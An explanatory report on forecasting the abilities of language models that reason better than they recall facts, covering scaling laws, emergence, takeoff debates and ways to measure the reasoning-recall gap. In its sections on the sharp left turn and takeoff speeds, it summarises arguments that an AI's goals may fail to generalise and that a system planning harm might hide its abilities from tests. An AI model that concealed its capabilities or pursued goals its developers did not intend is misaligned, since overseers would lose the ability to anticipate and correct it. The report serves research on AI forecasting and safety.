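# Are AI models that reason better than they recall facts harder to predict and control? How to forecast it, and the evidence on capability jumps

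## What the question asks and the terms it uses

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one piece at a time and learns its abilities from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models. The people who build or regulate them try to forecast what the next model will be able to do, partly because some abilities are dangerous, such as finding security flaws in software or helping someone make a weapon, and precautions take time to prepare. Forecasting is easiest when a model's abilities rise together, because you can then roughly predict most of its scores from a few. But some recent models solve hard problems in mathematics and programming about as well as the best models do, and are much worse at questions of fact. The question is whether these models are harder to predict and control than models of the same overall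 strength with more even abilities.

### How a language model is made

A model reads and writes text as tokens, which are short strings of characters. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word is usually several. The model uses the tokens so far to compute a probability for every token that might come next. A program picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The computation depends on the model's parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Small models have a few billion parameters, and the largest have a trillion or more.

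Training begins with pretraining, in which developers run the model over an enormous body of text. At each position, an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token that came next a little more probable. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment for policymakers to which over 100 independent experts contributed.

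Pretraining reduces a model's loss, which is the average of its penalties for predicting each token. The penalty is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token. A probability of 0.5 gives a penalty of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6.

Loss falls along a smooth curve as developers add parameters, data or computation, and a curve fitted to such measurements is a scaling law. One common form is

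L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

where C is the amount of computation spent on training, E is the loss that no amount of computation would remove, and A and α are constants estimated from smaller models. With α at 0.05, for instance, ten times the computation removes about 11% of the part above E. A developer can fit the curve on cheap training runs and read off the loss of an expensive one before paying for it. The extrapolation has to reach a long way, since by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*'s figures the computation behind the largest models has grown about fivefold a year.

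Loss is an average over every kind of text, though, and most people outside a laboratory care more about benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, such as a few hundred mathematics problems with known answers. A good forecast of the loss doesn't automatically give a good forecast of a benchmark score, and much of the difficulty in this subject comes from trying to predict one from the other.

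After pretraining, developers refine the model in further stages. The most important one for this report is reasoning training, known technically as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model gets problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics with a known result or code that must pass tests. It attempts each problem many times, writing out long working, and the training algorithm reinforces the attempts that end in a correct answer. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who worked at OpenAI in its early years, wrote in a year-end review quoted by Willison (2025) that models trained this way learn, without being shown how, to break problems into intermediate calculations and to go back and forth between strategies. According to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, all major general-purpose models now go through reinforcement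 learning to improve their reasoning.

A model's chain of thought is the working it writes out before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates it with a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it meets a grinder and sits dry until it drowns. A system without reasoning immediately answers "sugar cube", then tries to justify it line by line. A reasoning system lists a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, checks them against the clues, and chooses the coffee bean.

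These stages also explain how a model can reason much better than it recalls facts. Rewarding a model for correct algebra teaches it very little about Portuguese history. Models learn facts mainly in pretraining, and how many they retain depends heavily on their number of parameters. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests models on obscure facts for which more than one documented account exists. Within one family of models, Qwen3.5, the share of questions on which the model failed to produce any verified answer fell from 81.35% at 2 billion parameters to 8.50% at 397 billion. So a small model given a lot of reasoning training should reason well but know few facts. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe such a model in *VibeThinker-3B*. It has three billion parameters and, in their own tests, rivals far larger models in mathematics and code but trails them on questions that demand knowledge.

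### Recall and reasoning

In this report, recall means producing a fact from the model's own parameters, without search tools or supplied documents. Reasoning means deriving an answer by combining or transforming information through intermediate steps. These definitions follow *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which distinguishes the two by how much processing happens between the information and the answer. Recall involves little or none, while reasoning involves inference, calculation, comparison or keeping track of a changing situation.

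Naming the year Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas (1494) takes recall, because someone who has never learned the date, or anything that bears on it, can't work it out. Working out when a bus arrives takes reasoning if the question says that the bus leaves at 14:50, drives for three hours and 25 minutes and stops for 20 minutes on the way, because everything needed to reach 18:35 is in the question. Some questions need both. To say how old Leonardo da Vinci was when Spain and Portugal signed the treaty, a model has to recall his birth date and the date of the treaty, then subtract (he was 42). If it has the wrong birth year, it can subtract correctly and still give a wrong answer, and marking that answer wrong doesn't show which step failed.

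Most real tasks, like the Leonardo example, mix recall and reasoning. Wang and colleagues sort 24 benchmarks into knowledge-centric and reasoning-centric, but they treat the labels as tendencies along a continuum. They also point out that an accuracy figure can't show whether a model remembered a right answer or worked it out. If the bus problem appeared word for word in the training text, a model may be reciting the answer. Reasoning can also affect recall. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, some of the strongest models recalled substantially more when they reasoned before answering, while extra reasoning could cause smaller models to omit the less familiar account.

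The distinction between reasoning and recall is still useful, but raw percentages are a poor basis for comparing the two because tests differ in difficulty. A model that scores 80% on an easy mathematics test and 40% on a very hard trivia test may be typical of its peers. The reasoning-recall gap is therefore how far a model's standing among its peers on reasoning tests exceeds its standing on recall tests. A model that beats 90% of its peers at reasoning and 30% of them at recall has a large gap, whatever its raw scores. A model's capability profile is the wider pattern of its scores across different kinds of task.

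### Where the idea comes from

The idea of a model that reasons instead of remembering predates the models that fit it. In March 2023, as OpenAI released GPT-4, its chief executive Sam Altman told Rebecca Jarvis of ABC News that the right way to think of the company's models is as "a reasoning engine, not a fact database" (Good Morning America, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says AI will reshape society, acknowledges risks*, 2023). They were discussing misinformation, and Altman had been warning that models state invented things with complete confidence. He advised people not to use them as a primary source of accurate information. He acknowledged that a model can also serve as a fact database and hoped that it would become a reasoning engine "over time". His description was therefore partly a disclaimer and partly an ambition, rather than a measurement of GPT-4.

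At a conference run by the data company Snowflake in June 2025, Altman described a more specific version of this ambition. His ideal was a very small model with superhuman reasoning, a trillion tokens of context (the text a model can take in at once) and access to every tool imaginable. He called using models as databases "sort of ridiculous" because they are slow, expensive and broken in that role. BigDATAwire's *AI Agents To Drive Scientific Discovery Within a Year, Altman Predicts* (2025) reports these remarks and his caveat that OpenAI was not about to release such a model.

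Later that month, Karpathy gave the idea its usual name, "cognitive core", in a post about the race to build one. Blockchain.News' *The Race for LLM Cognitive Core* dates the post to 27 June 2025. *andrej karpathy on llm cognitive deficits*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, quotes his definition of a cognitive core as "a few billion param model that maximally sacrifices encyclopedic knowledge for capability".

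Karpathy explained the reasoning behind it in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He thinks pretraining does two unrelated things. The model picks up knowledge, and it also becomes intelligent by forming small internal algorithms that spot and complete patterns. He would keep the algorithms and remove much of the knowledge, because he suspects that models rely too much on memory and do badly when a task departs from what is on the internet. For example, when he wrote a custom routine to synchronise eight chips, his coding assistants kept trying to replace it with the standard component that most published code uses.

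That is suggestive, but it is one programmer's experience with the assistants of 2025, and Karpathy said only that knowledge is "probably" holding models back. Two details of the model he imagines matter more for forecasting. It keeps some basic knowledge, because a model that had to look up everything couldn't reason internally. And its core, at perhaps a billion parameters, detects when it lacks a fact and looks it up. A model that reasons much better than it recalls may not do this, and may instead reason skilfully from a date it has made up.

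### Three questions in place of one

Altman and Karpathy were describing something they would like to see built. Whether it would be harder to predict and control is a separate question, and one that involves claims that need different evidence.

To test whether such a model's scores are harder to predict, researchers have to record a forecast before seeing the result and then measure the error. They also have to compare the errors for models with a large gap between reasoning and recall with the errors for models of similar overall strength and a small gap. Unless the models are of similar strength, the comparison will mostly reflect the difference between new and old models, because strong reasoning is a recent development.

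One part of the question is whether the abilities of a model that reasons better than it recalls facts arrive in larger jumps. A jump is a gain larger than the earlier trend predicted, measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. For example, if the best score on a test had been rising by 10 points a year and a new model scores 25 points above the trend line for its release date, that is a jump of two and a half years. Scores can be hard to predict even without any jumps, if forecasts miss by a lot but are too high as often as they are too low.

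The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines control as the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, which includes adjusting or halting it. Some safeguards depend on limiting what a model knows, and others on foreseeing what it can do. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training text, for example, but how well this works depends a good deal on whether a strong reasoner can work out the missing part or fetch it with a search tool. Foresight matters for the frontier safety frameworks that twelve companies published or updated in 2025. These typically take the form of if-then commitments: if a model reaches a stated level of dangerous ability, the company applies a stated protection. A company that doesn't see that level coming may not have the protection ready. Other safeguards, such as a filter that blocks harmful output, don't obviously rely on limiting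 knowledge or on foresight.

The answers about prediction and control can differ. For example, a laboratory might forecast every mathematics score to within a point and still find that filtering its training data did nothing to limit the model's capabilities.

### Sharp is not the same as unpredicted

People who worry about sudden new abilities often don't distinguish sharp changes from unpredicted ones. A change is sharp if the score rises a lot over a short stretch of time, model size or computation. Whether it is unpredicted depends on how the scores compare with a forecast that somebody made, or could have made, beforehand.

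A sudden jump in a model's capability can be predictable. If a developer announces that its next model will be able to run a calculator, people who read the announcement will expect the model's score on ten-digit multiplication to go from near zero to near perfect in a day. Gradual progress can also go unnoticed. If scores on a test of dangerous chemistry rise by two points with every release, a laboratory that stopped running the test a year ago will miss the moment when they pass the laboratory's limit.

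The literature doesn't always keep the two apart. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines emergent capabilities as ones that arise unexpectedly and are hard to predict even with full information about the training setup. Its chapter on future capabilities applies the same term to "sudden jumps". By the first definition a gradual ability could count as emergent, and by the second a fully expected one could. In the sense used from here on, an emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger ones have, and that extrapolation from the smaller ones would not have predicted. (How much of the apparent suddenness comes from the way tests are scored is in dispute.)

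In the chapter's example, models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step, whereas growth in size had not brought a gradual improvement. A forecaster who extrapolated from model size alone would have missed the change, but one who had tried the new prompt a week earlier would have known about it. Calling a change "unpredicted" therefore always requires specifying the forecaster and the data and methods that forecaster had.

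For control, unpredictability is a bigger problem than sharpness, because a developer who expects a steep rise can have protections ready. But sharpness also shortens the time between the first visible sign of an ability and its full arrival, which leaves less time to correct a wrong forecast.

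## Why better reasoning might make a model harder to anticipate, and why it might not

Most of the arguments on this question are older than the models it concerns. They come from debates about whether AI would advance suddenly or whether anyone could steer it, so they need some adapting to apply to models that reason better than they recall facts.

### Facts come one at a time and methods don't

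A model that learns the date of the Treaty of Tordesillas gets better at questions about the treaty but not at chemistry. Learning a better method, such as checking each step before going on to the next, helps with multi-step problems in any field. If more of a strong reasoner's progress comes from methods than is the case for a model with a large store of facts, one improvement in training could raise its scores in many fields at once, including fields nobody was watching. A forecaster who had tracked each field separately would then be wrong about all of them at the same time.

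In late 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated a version of this question in blog posts that make up much of *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). They disagreed about whether a single AI could improve itself fast enough to overtake the rest of the world. Hanson held that what we inherit from the past is mostly content, meaning innovations that accumulate steadily in our bodies, minds, farming and industry. He thought changes in architecture, the overall design of a mind, added to this only occasionally. Yudkowsky held that intelligence is mostly architecture, and that it is the ability to learn many things rather than knowledge of them. He argued that a well-designed mind would need less data and computation than a human, so it could start out ignorant and catch up quickly.

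Hanson explained both sides further in Overcoming Bias' *Debating Yudkowsky*, after the two debated again, live, in 2011. Yudkowsky had argued that powerful insights into thinking in general remain undiscovered. He pointed to the common factor behind people's scores on different mental tests, and to how completely humans came to dominate chimpanzees, as signs of this. Hanson replied that people's abilities could correlate for more ordinary reasons, such as who marries whom or the overall chemistry of the brain. He thought humans pulled ahead because language let them accumulate insights through culture. He also cited research on innovation, which finds that most of the value comes from many small improvements. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he thinks the key to intelligence is having many tools, none of them fully general. If he is right, a model's gains should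 come largely field by field, and the premise that better methods carry over widely is false.

Both men assumed that you can tell content from architecture, which is doubtful. Yudkowsky counted some knowledge as architecture, such as knowing to look for causes. The line is even harder to draw in a language model, because it learns facts and methods from the same text and stores both in the same parameters. It isn't obvious whether "check that the units match" is a fact about physics or a method of reasoning. Karpathy's plan to keep a model's algorithms and discard most of its knowledge depends on the same separation.

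Events since then have favoured Hanson on some points and Yudkowsky on others. Hanson expected AI to begin with uploaded human brains, which Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* judges less likely now that machine learning has advanced so much faster than uploading. He also saw promise in Cyc, a project to write out common knowledge by hand. Yudkowsky dismissed it, and today's leading models don't work that way. But Hanson also said in 2011 that most AI successes come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods more vigorously. That describes much of the following decade fairly well, whereas Yudkowsky had expected good design to matter far more than computation. In 2017 DeepMind's program AlphaGo Zero became the strongest Go player yet without studying any human games. Yudkowsky cited this as evidence for his view, and Hanson answered that his own view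 had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly.

People who have since scored the debate disagree about who did better, partly because few of the original claims were precise enough to score. Language models, the most relevant development, don't fit either position well because they acquired fairly general methods by absorbing an enormous amount of content. So the history doesn't settle whether better methods carry over from field to field, and training experiments are better evidence.

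### More combinations than anyone can test

With 100 skills, there are 4,950 possible pairs, 161,700 triples and about 3.9 million sets of four. If testers write 5,000 tests, each for a different combination, they can cover every pair, but only 3% of the triples or about 0.1% of the sets of four. If better reasoning means combining more skills in one task, each improvement adds possible tasks much faster than testers can add tests. The tested share then shrinks, and the model is more likely to have an ability that nobody has looked for.

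Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, give a mathematical reason to expect models to handle skill combinations they have never seen. They treat text as pieces that each require a random handful of skills, and assume that a model's mistakes on comprehension questions about a piece closely track its excess loss, the part of the loss above the minimum E. They define competence on one or more skills as the share of questions a model gets right in pieces that need all of those skills.

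If two pieces of text are joined and a mistake on either counts as a failure, the model's failure rate at most doubles. A larger model with half the excess loss brings the rate on joined pieces back down to the smaller model's rate on single pieces. Joined pieces involve pairs of skills in the way that single pieces involve single skills, so the theory guarantees the larger model the same competence on pairs that it guaranteed the smaller model on single skills. Under the scaling law that Arora and Goyal use, ten times the parameters and data roughly halve the excess loss, so each tenfold increase doubles the size of the combinations a model can handle, from single skills to pairs, then to sets of four. Because the possible combinations far outnumber the pieces of training text, a model competent on even a tenth of the combinations must have learned many that it never saw.

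The same theorem also counts against the claim that combinations are unpredictable, because it implies that competence on them improves at a predictable rate. But the result is an average over random combinations, and a forecaster worried about dangerous abilities usually cares about one specialised area. Arora and Goyal say that their theory can't predict how fast loss falls within such an area, for example science or mathematical reasoning.

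*Skill-Mix* (Yu, Kaur and colleagues, 2023) tests the idea. A program picks a set number of skills at random from a list of 101 and a topic from a list of 100, then prompts the model to write a few sentences on the topic that illustrate every skill. One prompt asked for three sentences about dueling that showed self-serving bias, metaphor, statistical syllogism and common-knowledge physics. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five skills, while most models of the time struggled with three. By the paper's estimate, at least a third of GPT-4's correct five-skill answers used a mix of skills and topic that was absent from its training text.

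Skill-Mix also suggests a good reply to the worry about shrinking coverage, which is to test a random sample of skill combinations. A list of 1,000 skills has more than 10 billion sets of four, but a few hundred random draws are enough to estimate the average score. With 400 draws, the standard error is at most 2.5 percentage points however many combinations exist, just as a poll of a thousand voters works about as well in a large country as in a small one. Random sampling is much worse at finding rare hazards. If one combination in 10,000 is dangerous, 400 draws have about a 4% chance of including a dangerous one.

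Ordinary benchmark scores could also mislead a forecaster about this ability. In 2023, before reasoning training became standard, several models that ranked above LLaMA-2-70B-Chat on a popular leaderboard did worse than it on Skill-Mix. Yu and colleagues suspect that developers had trained those models for the leaderboard.

More recent experiments have tested whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to combine skills. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), some models were trained on single operations, such as one change to a short list of numbers, and others on chains of operations. Training on chains greatly improved performance on chains and mostly preserved or improved performance on single operations, while training on single operations often improved performance on them but didn't reliably help with chains. *From Reasoning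 Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) trained models only on chains of three functions and tested them on chains of two to eight. Reinforcement learning improved performance little on combinations the models had already seen, and much more on new ones. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that a model generalised better to unfamiliar problems if it had learned the separate skills before reinforcement learning on combined tasks. Starting from worked examples of the combined tasks helped more on familiar kinds of problem.

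These results come from controlled exercises, some on very small models, and may not carry over to the largest ones. If they do, new combinations of skills are most likely where a model already has the component skills and has practised combining some of them. A developer can narrow the search for new combinations considerably because it knows which skills its model has and which combinations it has practised, information that outsiders usually lack.

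### What a list of training topics rules out

A model can recall only what it learned in training, so an examiner with a complete list of training topics could rule out recall of whole subjects without running a test. But the list doesn't show the limits of what the model can derive. For example, the product of 48,217 and 3,906 probably doesn't appear in any document, but a model that can multiply can produce it. So the more a model's abilities depend on derivation, the less an examiner can learn from the list.

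The theorem about combinations comes closest to formally supporting this. Arora and Goyal contrast their result with the "stochastic parrots" view that every behaviour a model learns already appeared in its training text. If that view were right, a thorough enough inventory of the text would include everything the model could do.

Reasoning still can't produce a fact such as the name of a ship's cook in 1494 if nothing in the training text bears on it. The list therefore still limits what a model can do with facts of that kind, unless it can get them from a search tool or documents (whether outside facts give developers a point of control is a separate question). The limit on recall is also less useful for forecasting than it sounds. Developers rarely release their training text, as Yu and colleagues note, and a list of topics for a general-purpose model would include nearly everything people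 write about. A forecaster therefore loses useful information only when a model's training text is narrow and well documented.

### The sharp left turn

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, made a more alarming argument in a 2022 essay, *A central AI alignment problem*. He expects that at some point an AI's abilities will generalise far beyond its training, so that it masters fields such as physics and bioengineering without being trained in them specifically. He calls this the sharp left turn. He also expects that alignment, meaning the match between what a system pursues and what its developers want, won't generalise as far.

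His reason for the difference is that bad reasoning gets corrected by its results. False beliefs lead to failed predictions and bad plans don't work, so systems that get results tend to converge on the same effective methods. Nothing similar corrects a goal that differs from the one the developers intended. His main example is human evolution, where natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants but produced people who can reach the Moon and don't aim to have as many descendants as possible.

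If Soares is right, tests run before the turn are weak evidence about behaviour after it. A model that relies mainly on general methods seems a natural candidate for such a turn, though Soares wasn't writing about models with weak recall and his argument doesn't require weak recall.

Soares's claim that alignment lags behind abilities could be true even if his claim that abilities generalise abruptly is false. The evidence for abruptness relies heavily on the human case, which Hanson attributes to culture. Culture builds up over many generations and gives only minor benefits until there is enough of it. If abilities generalised slowly, a developer might predict every test score correctly and still find that a model that behaved well in mathematics behaved badly in biology. Soares's argument therefore bears more on control than on prediction, and evidence of smooth progress wouldn't refute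 the part about alignment.

### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Deep Ganguli and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic described a different problem in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). Loss is an average over so much text that one ability can change greatly while the smooth loss curve hardly moves. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to a sum, and a model's average loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0 as it learns to add. The overall loss falls by 0.0003, too little to notice on the curve.

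"Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models" (2022) gives three-digit addition in the GPT-3 models as one example of an abrupt jump in ability. Models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of the sums right, the 13-billion model about 8%, and the 175-billion model about 80%. The paper concludes that a developer can be confident that a larger model will be better overall and still not know what it will be able to do.

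Part of the steepness may come from the scoring, since a sum counts as right only if every digit is right. Tasks with many steps can show thresholds for the same reason. The argument also applies to language models in general, because average loss hides a newly learned fact about Portuguese history just as well as a newly learned way of adding. Ganguli and colleagues' point supports the claim that strong reasoners are harder to predict only if scores on reasoning tasks follow loss less closely than scores on recall tasks do. That may be true, but their paper wasn't designed to test it.

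### Why such a model might be easier to anticipate

If one general ability lies behind most of a model's scores, a forecaster needs to estimate only that ability. Here is a simple version. Put every test on a common scale with a standard deviation of 1, and suppose each score is the sum of a general part, shared by all the tests, and a specific part unrelated to the others:

score = √ρ · g + √(1 − ρ) · s

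Here g is the general ability, s is the specific part, and ρ is the correlation between any two tests. Someone who knows g will make errors with a standard deviation of √(1 − ρ). With ρ at 0.2 that is 0.89, barely better than guessing the average. With ρ at 0.8 it is 0.45, about half as large. If reasoning carries over between fields and knowledge doesn't, scores that depend on reasoning should have the higher ρ. The premise that made strong reasoners look alarming, that one method pays off in many places, then makes them easier to forecast. (Whether real scores have a strong common factor is an empirical matter, and the formula only says what would follow.)

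This has two difficulties. First, a forecaster needs at least two numbers for a model with a large reasoning-recall gap, one for reasoning and one for recall. Second, the forecaster needs a value for g. If they are working from a few scores on a finished model, a high ρ is helpful. If the model doesn't exist yet, they have to predict g as well, and a mistake about g shifts every forecast in the same direction. Unrelated abilities allow more independent mistakes, but each is much less serious because some forecasts are too high and others too low, so the average is still about right.

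A second reason for doubt is that models' factual knowledge is uneven too. The case against strong reasoners wrongly assumes that forecasters can take other models' knowledge for granted. From the Qwen3.5 results described earlier, a forecaster can estimate fairly well how many obscure facts a larger model will know, but has very little idea which ones. By contrast, a model that has correctly multiplied fifty pairs of five-digit numbers will probably get the next pair right. For anyone who needs to know whether a model can do one particular thing, a reliable method may therefore be easier to forecast than a patchy memory. This advantage disappears if the method is unreliable, because a model that multiplies correctly half the time, for reasons nobody understands, is no easier to forecast than one that knows half the facts.

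The most developed case for predictability is *Takeoff Speeds*, a 2018 post by AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano that took up some of Hanson's side of the debate. In Astral Codex Ten's summary, people who can build something impressive could probably have built a slightly worse version a little earlier, and someone usually would have, because it would still have been useful. Transformative technologies should therefore rarely appear without weaker forerunners. Christiano turned this into a measurable prediction that the world economy will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year, though he gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

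According to this argument, for example, a model will be able to break into badly defended computers before a later one can break into well-defended ones. A forecaster who tests for the weaker ability therefore gets a warning, and this applies to strong reasoners as much as to any other model.

Yudkowsky replied that progress may look gradual only on a measure that people identify afterwards. Astral Codex Ten illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ starts at 0.1 and triples every year. The year it triples from 5 to 15, someone publishes a paper in a minor journal, and the year it triples from 66 to 200, society changes completely. Yudkowsky added that a system planning harm might hide its abilities, in which case the tests would miss the forerunner. He also said that the steps from rhesus monkey to chimpanzee and from chimpanzee to human each involved roughly a fourfold increase in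 neurons, but only the second led to mathematics and spacecraft.

Christiano answered that evolution wasn't selecting chimpanzees for technology or science, so simple changes that would have greatly improved those abilities could go unmade for a long time. He argued that AI companies do select for usefulness, and would already have made any simple change that greatly improved their products. Yudkowsky agreed that companies aim for generality in a way that evolution didn't, but he didn't accept that progress would therefore be gradual. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the chimpanzee comparison deserves little weight. That seems right, because it is a single case and the two sides disagree about what caused it.

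But Christiano wrote in the same answer that "features of the technology that aren't being optimized change rapidly all the time", which limits his argument. In reasoning training, developers optimise mainly for mathematics and code. His argument is a good reason to expect steady progress there, but a much weaker one for abilities that improve as a side effect. It also implies only that a weaker version will exist. If developers release a model every four months and an ability goes from useless to strong in six, there may be just one intermediate model, and somebody has to test it for that ability in time.

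### What each argument leads us to expect

The argument about general methods and the argument about general ability both predict that scores in many fields will rise together, so a joint rise wouldn't show which is right. Researchers could distinguish between them by comparing the size of the forecast errors for models of similar overall strength.

| If this is right | Forecasters should see this |
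|---|---|
| General methods pay off in many fields at once | Reasoning training raises scores in fields it didn't include, and forecasts made field by field are too low in most of them at the same time |
| Combinations outrun testing | Models succeed at combinations they never practised, and scores on single skills predict this poorly |
| Topic lists don't limit derivation | When a question supplies the facts, strong reasoners solve problems in subjects missing from their training text |
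| The sharp left turn | Abilities rise steeply in several unpractised fields, and good behaviour learned elsewhere fails to carry over to them |
| Loss is predictable and abilities aren't | Forecasts of loss hold up while forecasts of individual scores miss, by more on reasoning tests than on recall tests if the gap matters |
| One general ability lies behind most scores | A few test results predict the remaining scores better for models with a large gap than for their peers |
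| Stores of fact are uneven too | Forecasts of whether a model will answer a particular question are at least as bad for recall as for reasoning |
| A weaker version usually comes first | Tests of earlier models show partial success before a strong ability arrives, and large jumps are rare, especially on tasks that developers train for |

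## Measuring how far a model's reasoning exceeds its recall

To test several of the predictions in that table, researchers have to compare models of similar overall strength that differ in how far their reasoning exceeds their recall. They can calculate this excess, the reasoning-recall gap, in more than one sensible way, and the results can differ a lot.

### From test scores to a gap

Researchers choose some recall tests and some reasoning tests and run every model on all of them. They average each model's recall scores and, separately, its reasoning scores. Because the tests differ in difficulty, they put the two averages on a common scale, then subtract the recall average from the reasoning average.

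Wang and colleagues provide formulas for everything except the subtraction. They ran 16 models, with between 2 billion and about 30 billion parameters, on their 24 benchmarks. If s(m, d) is the score of model m on test d, and there are n recall tests, the model's recall average is

K(m) = (1/n) · Σ s(m, d)

The reasoning average, R(m), is the same calculation over the reasoning tests. They then rescale each average so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

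K′(m) = (K(m) − lowest K) / (highest K − lowest K)

The same formula turns R(m) into R′(m), and the gap is then

G(m) = R′(m) − K′(m)

Suppose the recall averages in a group of models range from 40% to 80% and the reasoning averages from 20% to 70%. A model that averages 50% on recall and 60% on reasoning gets 0.25 for recall and 0.8 for reasoning, so its gap is 0.55.

The averages depend on which tests they include and how many scores each test contributes. Wang and colleagues' benchmarks produce 10 recall scores and 20 reasoning scores, all with equal weight. Four of the reasoning scores come from four years of the AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, so 120 problems make up a fifth of the reasoning average. Three of the 10 recall scores come from HaluEval, which requires a model to judge whether a text contains something invented, rather than to produce a fact.

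You can also put the two averages on a common scale by counting how many other models each model beats on each. This reflects a model's standing among its peers more closely, and one very weak model can't distort it.

### VibeThinker-3B as a worked example

Xu and colleagues report that VibeThinker-3B, their three-billion-parameter model, scored 94.3% on AIME26, the 2026 competition, and they list 91.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, a flagship Google model. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 very hard multiple-choice science questions, VibeThinker scored 70.2% and Gemini 3 Pro 91.9%. If AIME26 stands for reasoning and GPQA-Diamond for recall, both versions of the gap can be calculated for the 22 models with both scores in the paper's tables. Four of them are below.

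| Model | AIME26 | GPQA-Diamond | Gap after rescaling to 0–1 | Gap in share of other models beaten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VibeThinker-3B | 94.3% | 70.2% | 0.40 | 57 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.2% | 80.1% | 0.19 | 14 points |
| Olmo-3-Think (7B) | 69.1% | 46.2% | 0.42 | 5 points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.7% | 91.9% | −0.07 | −33 points |

VibeThinker outscores 18 of the other 21 models (86%) on AIME26 but six (29%) on GPQA-Diamond, a gap of 57 percentage points. Gemini 3 Pro has a negative gap on either scale because it ranks first on GPQA-Diamond and eighth on AIME26.

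The two methods give very different results for Olmo-3-Think. Rescaling gives it a slightly larger gap than VibeThinker, although it scores near the bottom on both tests. This happens because one very weak model, SmolLM3, sets the bottom of the AIME26 scale at 41.0%, which makes Olmo-3-Think's rescaled score for its 69.1% much higher than it otherwise would be.

Ranks have the opposite problem, because they exaggerate small differences. Seven of the 22 models scored between 93.2% and 95.8% on AIME26, which has only 30 problems, so they differ by less than one problem. If VibeThinker had solved one problem fewer, it would have beaten 13 models instead of 18, and its gap would have been 33 points, still the largest of the 22. It makes sense to calculate the gap both ways and trust it only when the two results roughly agree.

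A simple measure of a model's overall strength is the average of its two standings. By that measure, VibeThinker (57%) is close to GPT-OSS-120B (64%), an open model from OpenAI with a much smaller gap, so the two would make a reasonable pair for testing whether the gap affects predictability.

These are all the developer's figures. Xu and colleagues ran VibeThinker themselves and took the other models' scores from published reports and leaderboards where they could, so the test conditions may differ. They removed training examples that overlapped with the tests. They also entered the model in eight recent programming contests on the website LeetCode, where it passed 123 of 128 first submissions. Those contests took place within two months of the model's publication, so its programming scores are less likely to come from memorised answers. The size of the gap still needs confirmation from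 people who didn't build the model.

### Comparing fast answers with slow ones

The July 2025 method of Yang, Gao and Wu (2025), in *Decoupling Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs*, uses the same questions for both abilities. They ask a model each question twice. The first prompt tells it to reply with a single letter and no reasoning, and the second tells it to think at length before answering. They treat accuracy on the fast answers as a measure of knowledge and the improvement from thinking as a measure of reasoning:

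reasoning gain = slow accuracy − fast accuracy = share corrected − share spoiled

The second half of the equation accounts for right answers that thinking turns into wrong ones. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, a 14-billion-parameter model from the Qwen family got 75.2% of its fast answers right and 78.7% of its slow ones. Thinking corrected 9.1% of the answers and spoiled 5.5%. For the smallest LLaMA model, with a billion parameters, thinking corrected 17.9% and spoiled 17.3%, so it barely improved the model's accuracy.

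The method detects models that reason better than they recall facts. QwQ 32B, which was trained to reason, got 77.7% of its fast answers right, slightly fewer than an ordinary Qwen model of the same size (79.5%). But thinking raised its score by 7.9 points, compared with only 1.5 for the ordinary model. The gains also vary plausibly by subject. Averaged over the 15 models that Yang and colleagues tested, thinking added 19.0 points in mathematics and 11.5 in physics, but lowered scores by 1.4 points in history and 3.0 in political science.

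This approach avoids having to decide which tests count as recall. But the reasoning gain depends partly on how many wrong answers a model has left to correct. LLaMA 8B gained 5.4 points and LLaMA 70B only 1.3, although both corrected about two-fifths of their wrong answers. The share of wrong answers corrected is therefore better for comparing a weak model with a strong one.

A fast answer isn't always recall, either. If a model multiplies two small numbers correctly without writing anything down, the method counts that as recall. So the method measures how much written working helps, which is useful to know but isn't quite the gap between reasoning and recall.

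### Why a smaller model loses facts first

VibeThinker is an extreme case of a common pattern. Within a family of models, Wang and colleagues found that recall scores rise more consistently with size than reasoning scores do. They warn that size may not cause the difference, because larger models also differ in architecture, training data and later training.

The scoring scale also affects how gains in recall and reasoning compare. In the scores Wang and colleagues list for their example, Google's Gemma 3 family, average recall and average reasoning both rise by about 13 to 15 points between the 4-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions. Yet they describe the gain in recall as substantial and the gain in reasoning as only modest. The reasoning gain looks smaller after rescaling because the 16 models differ more in reasoning than in recall, so the same number of points is a smaller share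 of the range.

Yang and colleagues' results suggest a clearer difference. Between the Qwen models with 1.5 billion and 32 billion parameters, accuracy on fast answers rose by 25.6 points and the gain from thinking by 5.4. (Some of that difference comes from the larger model having fewer errors to correct.)

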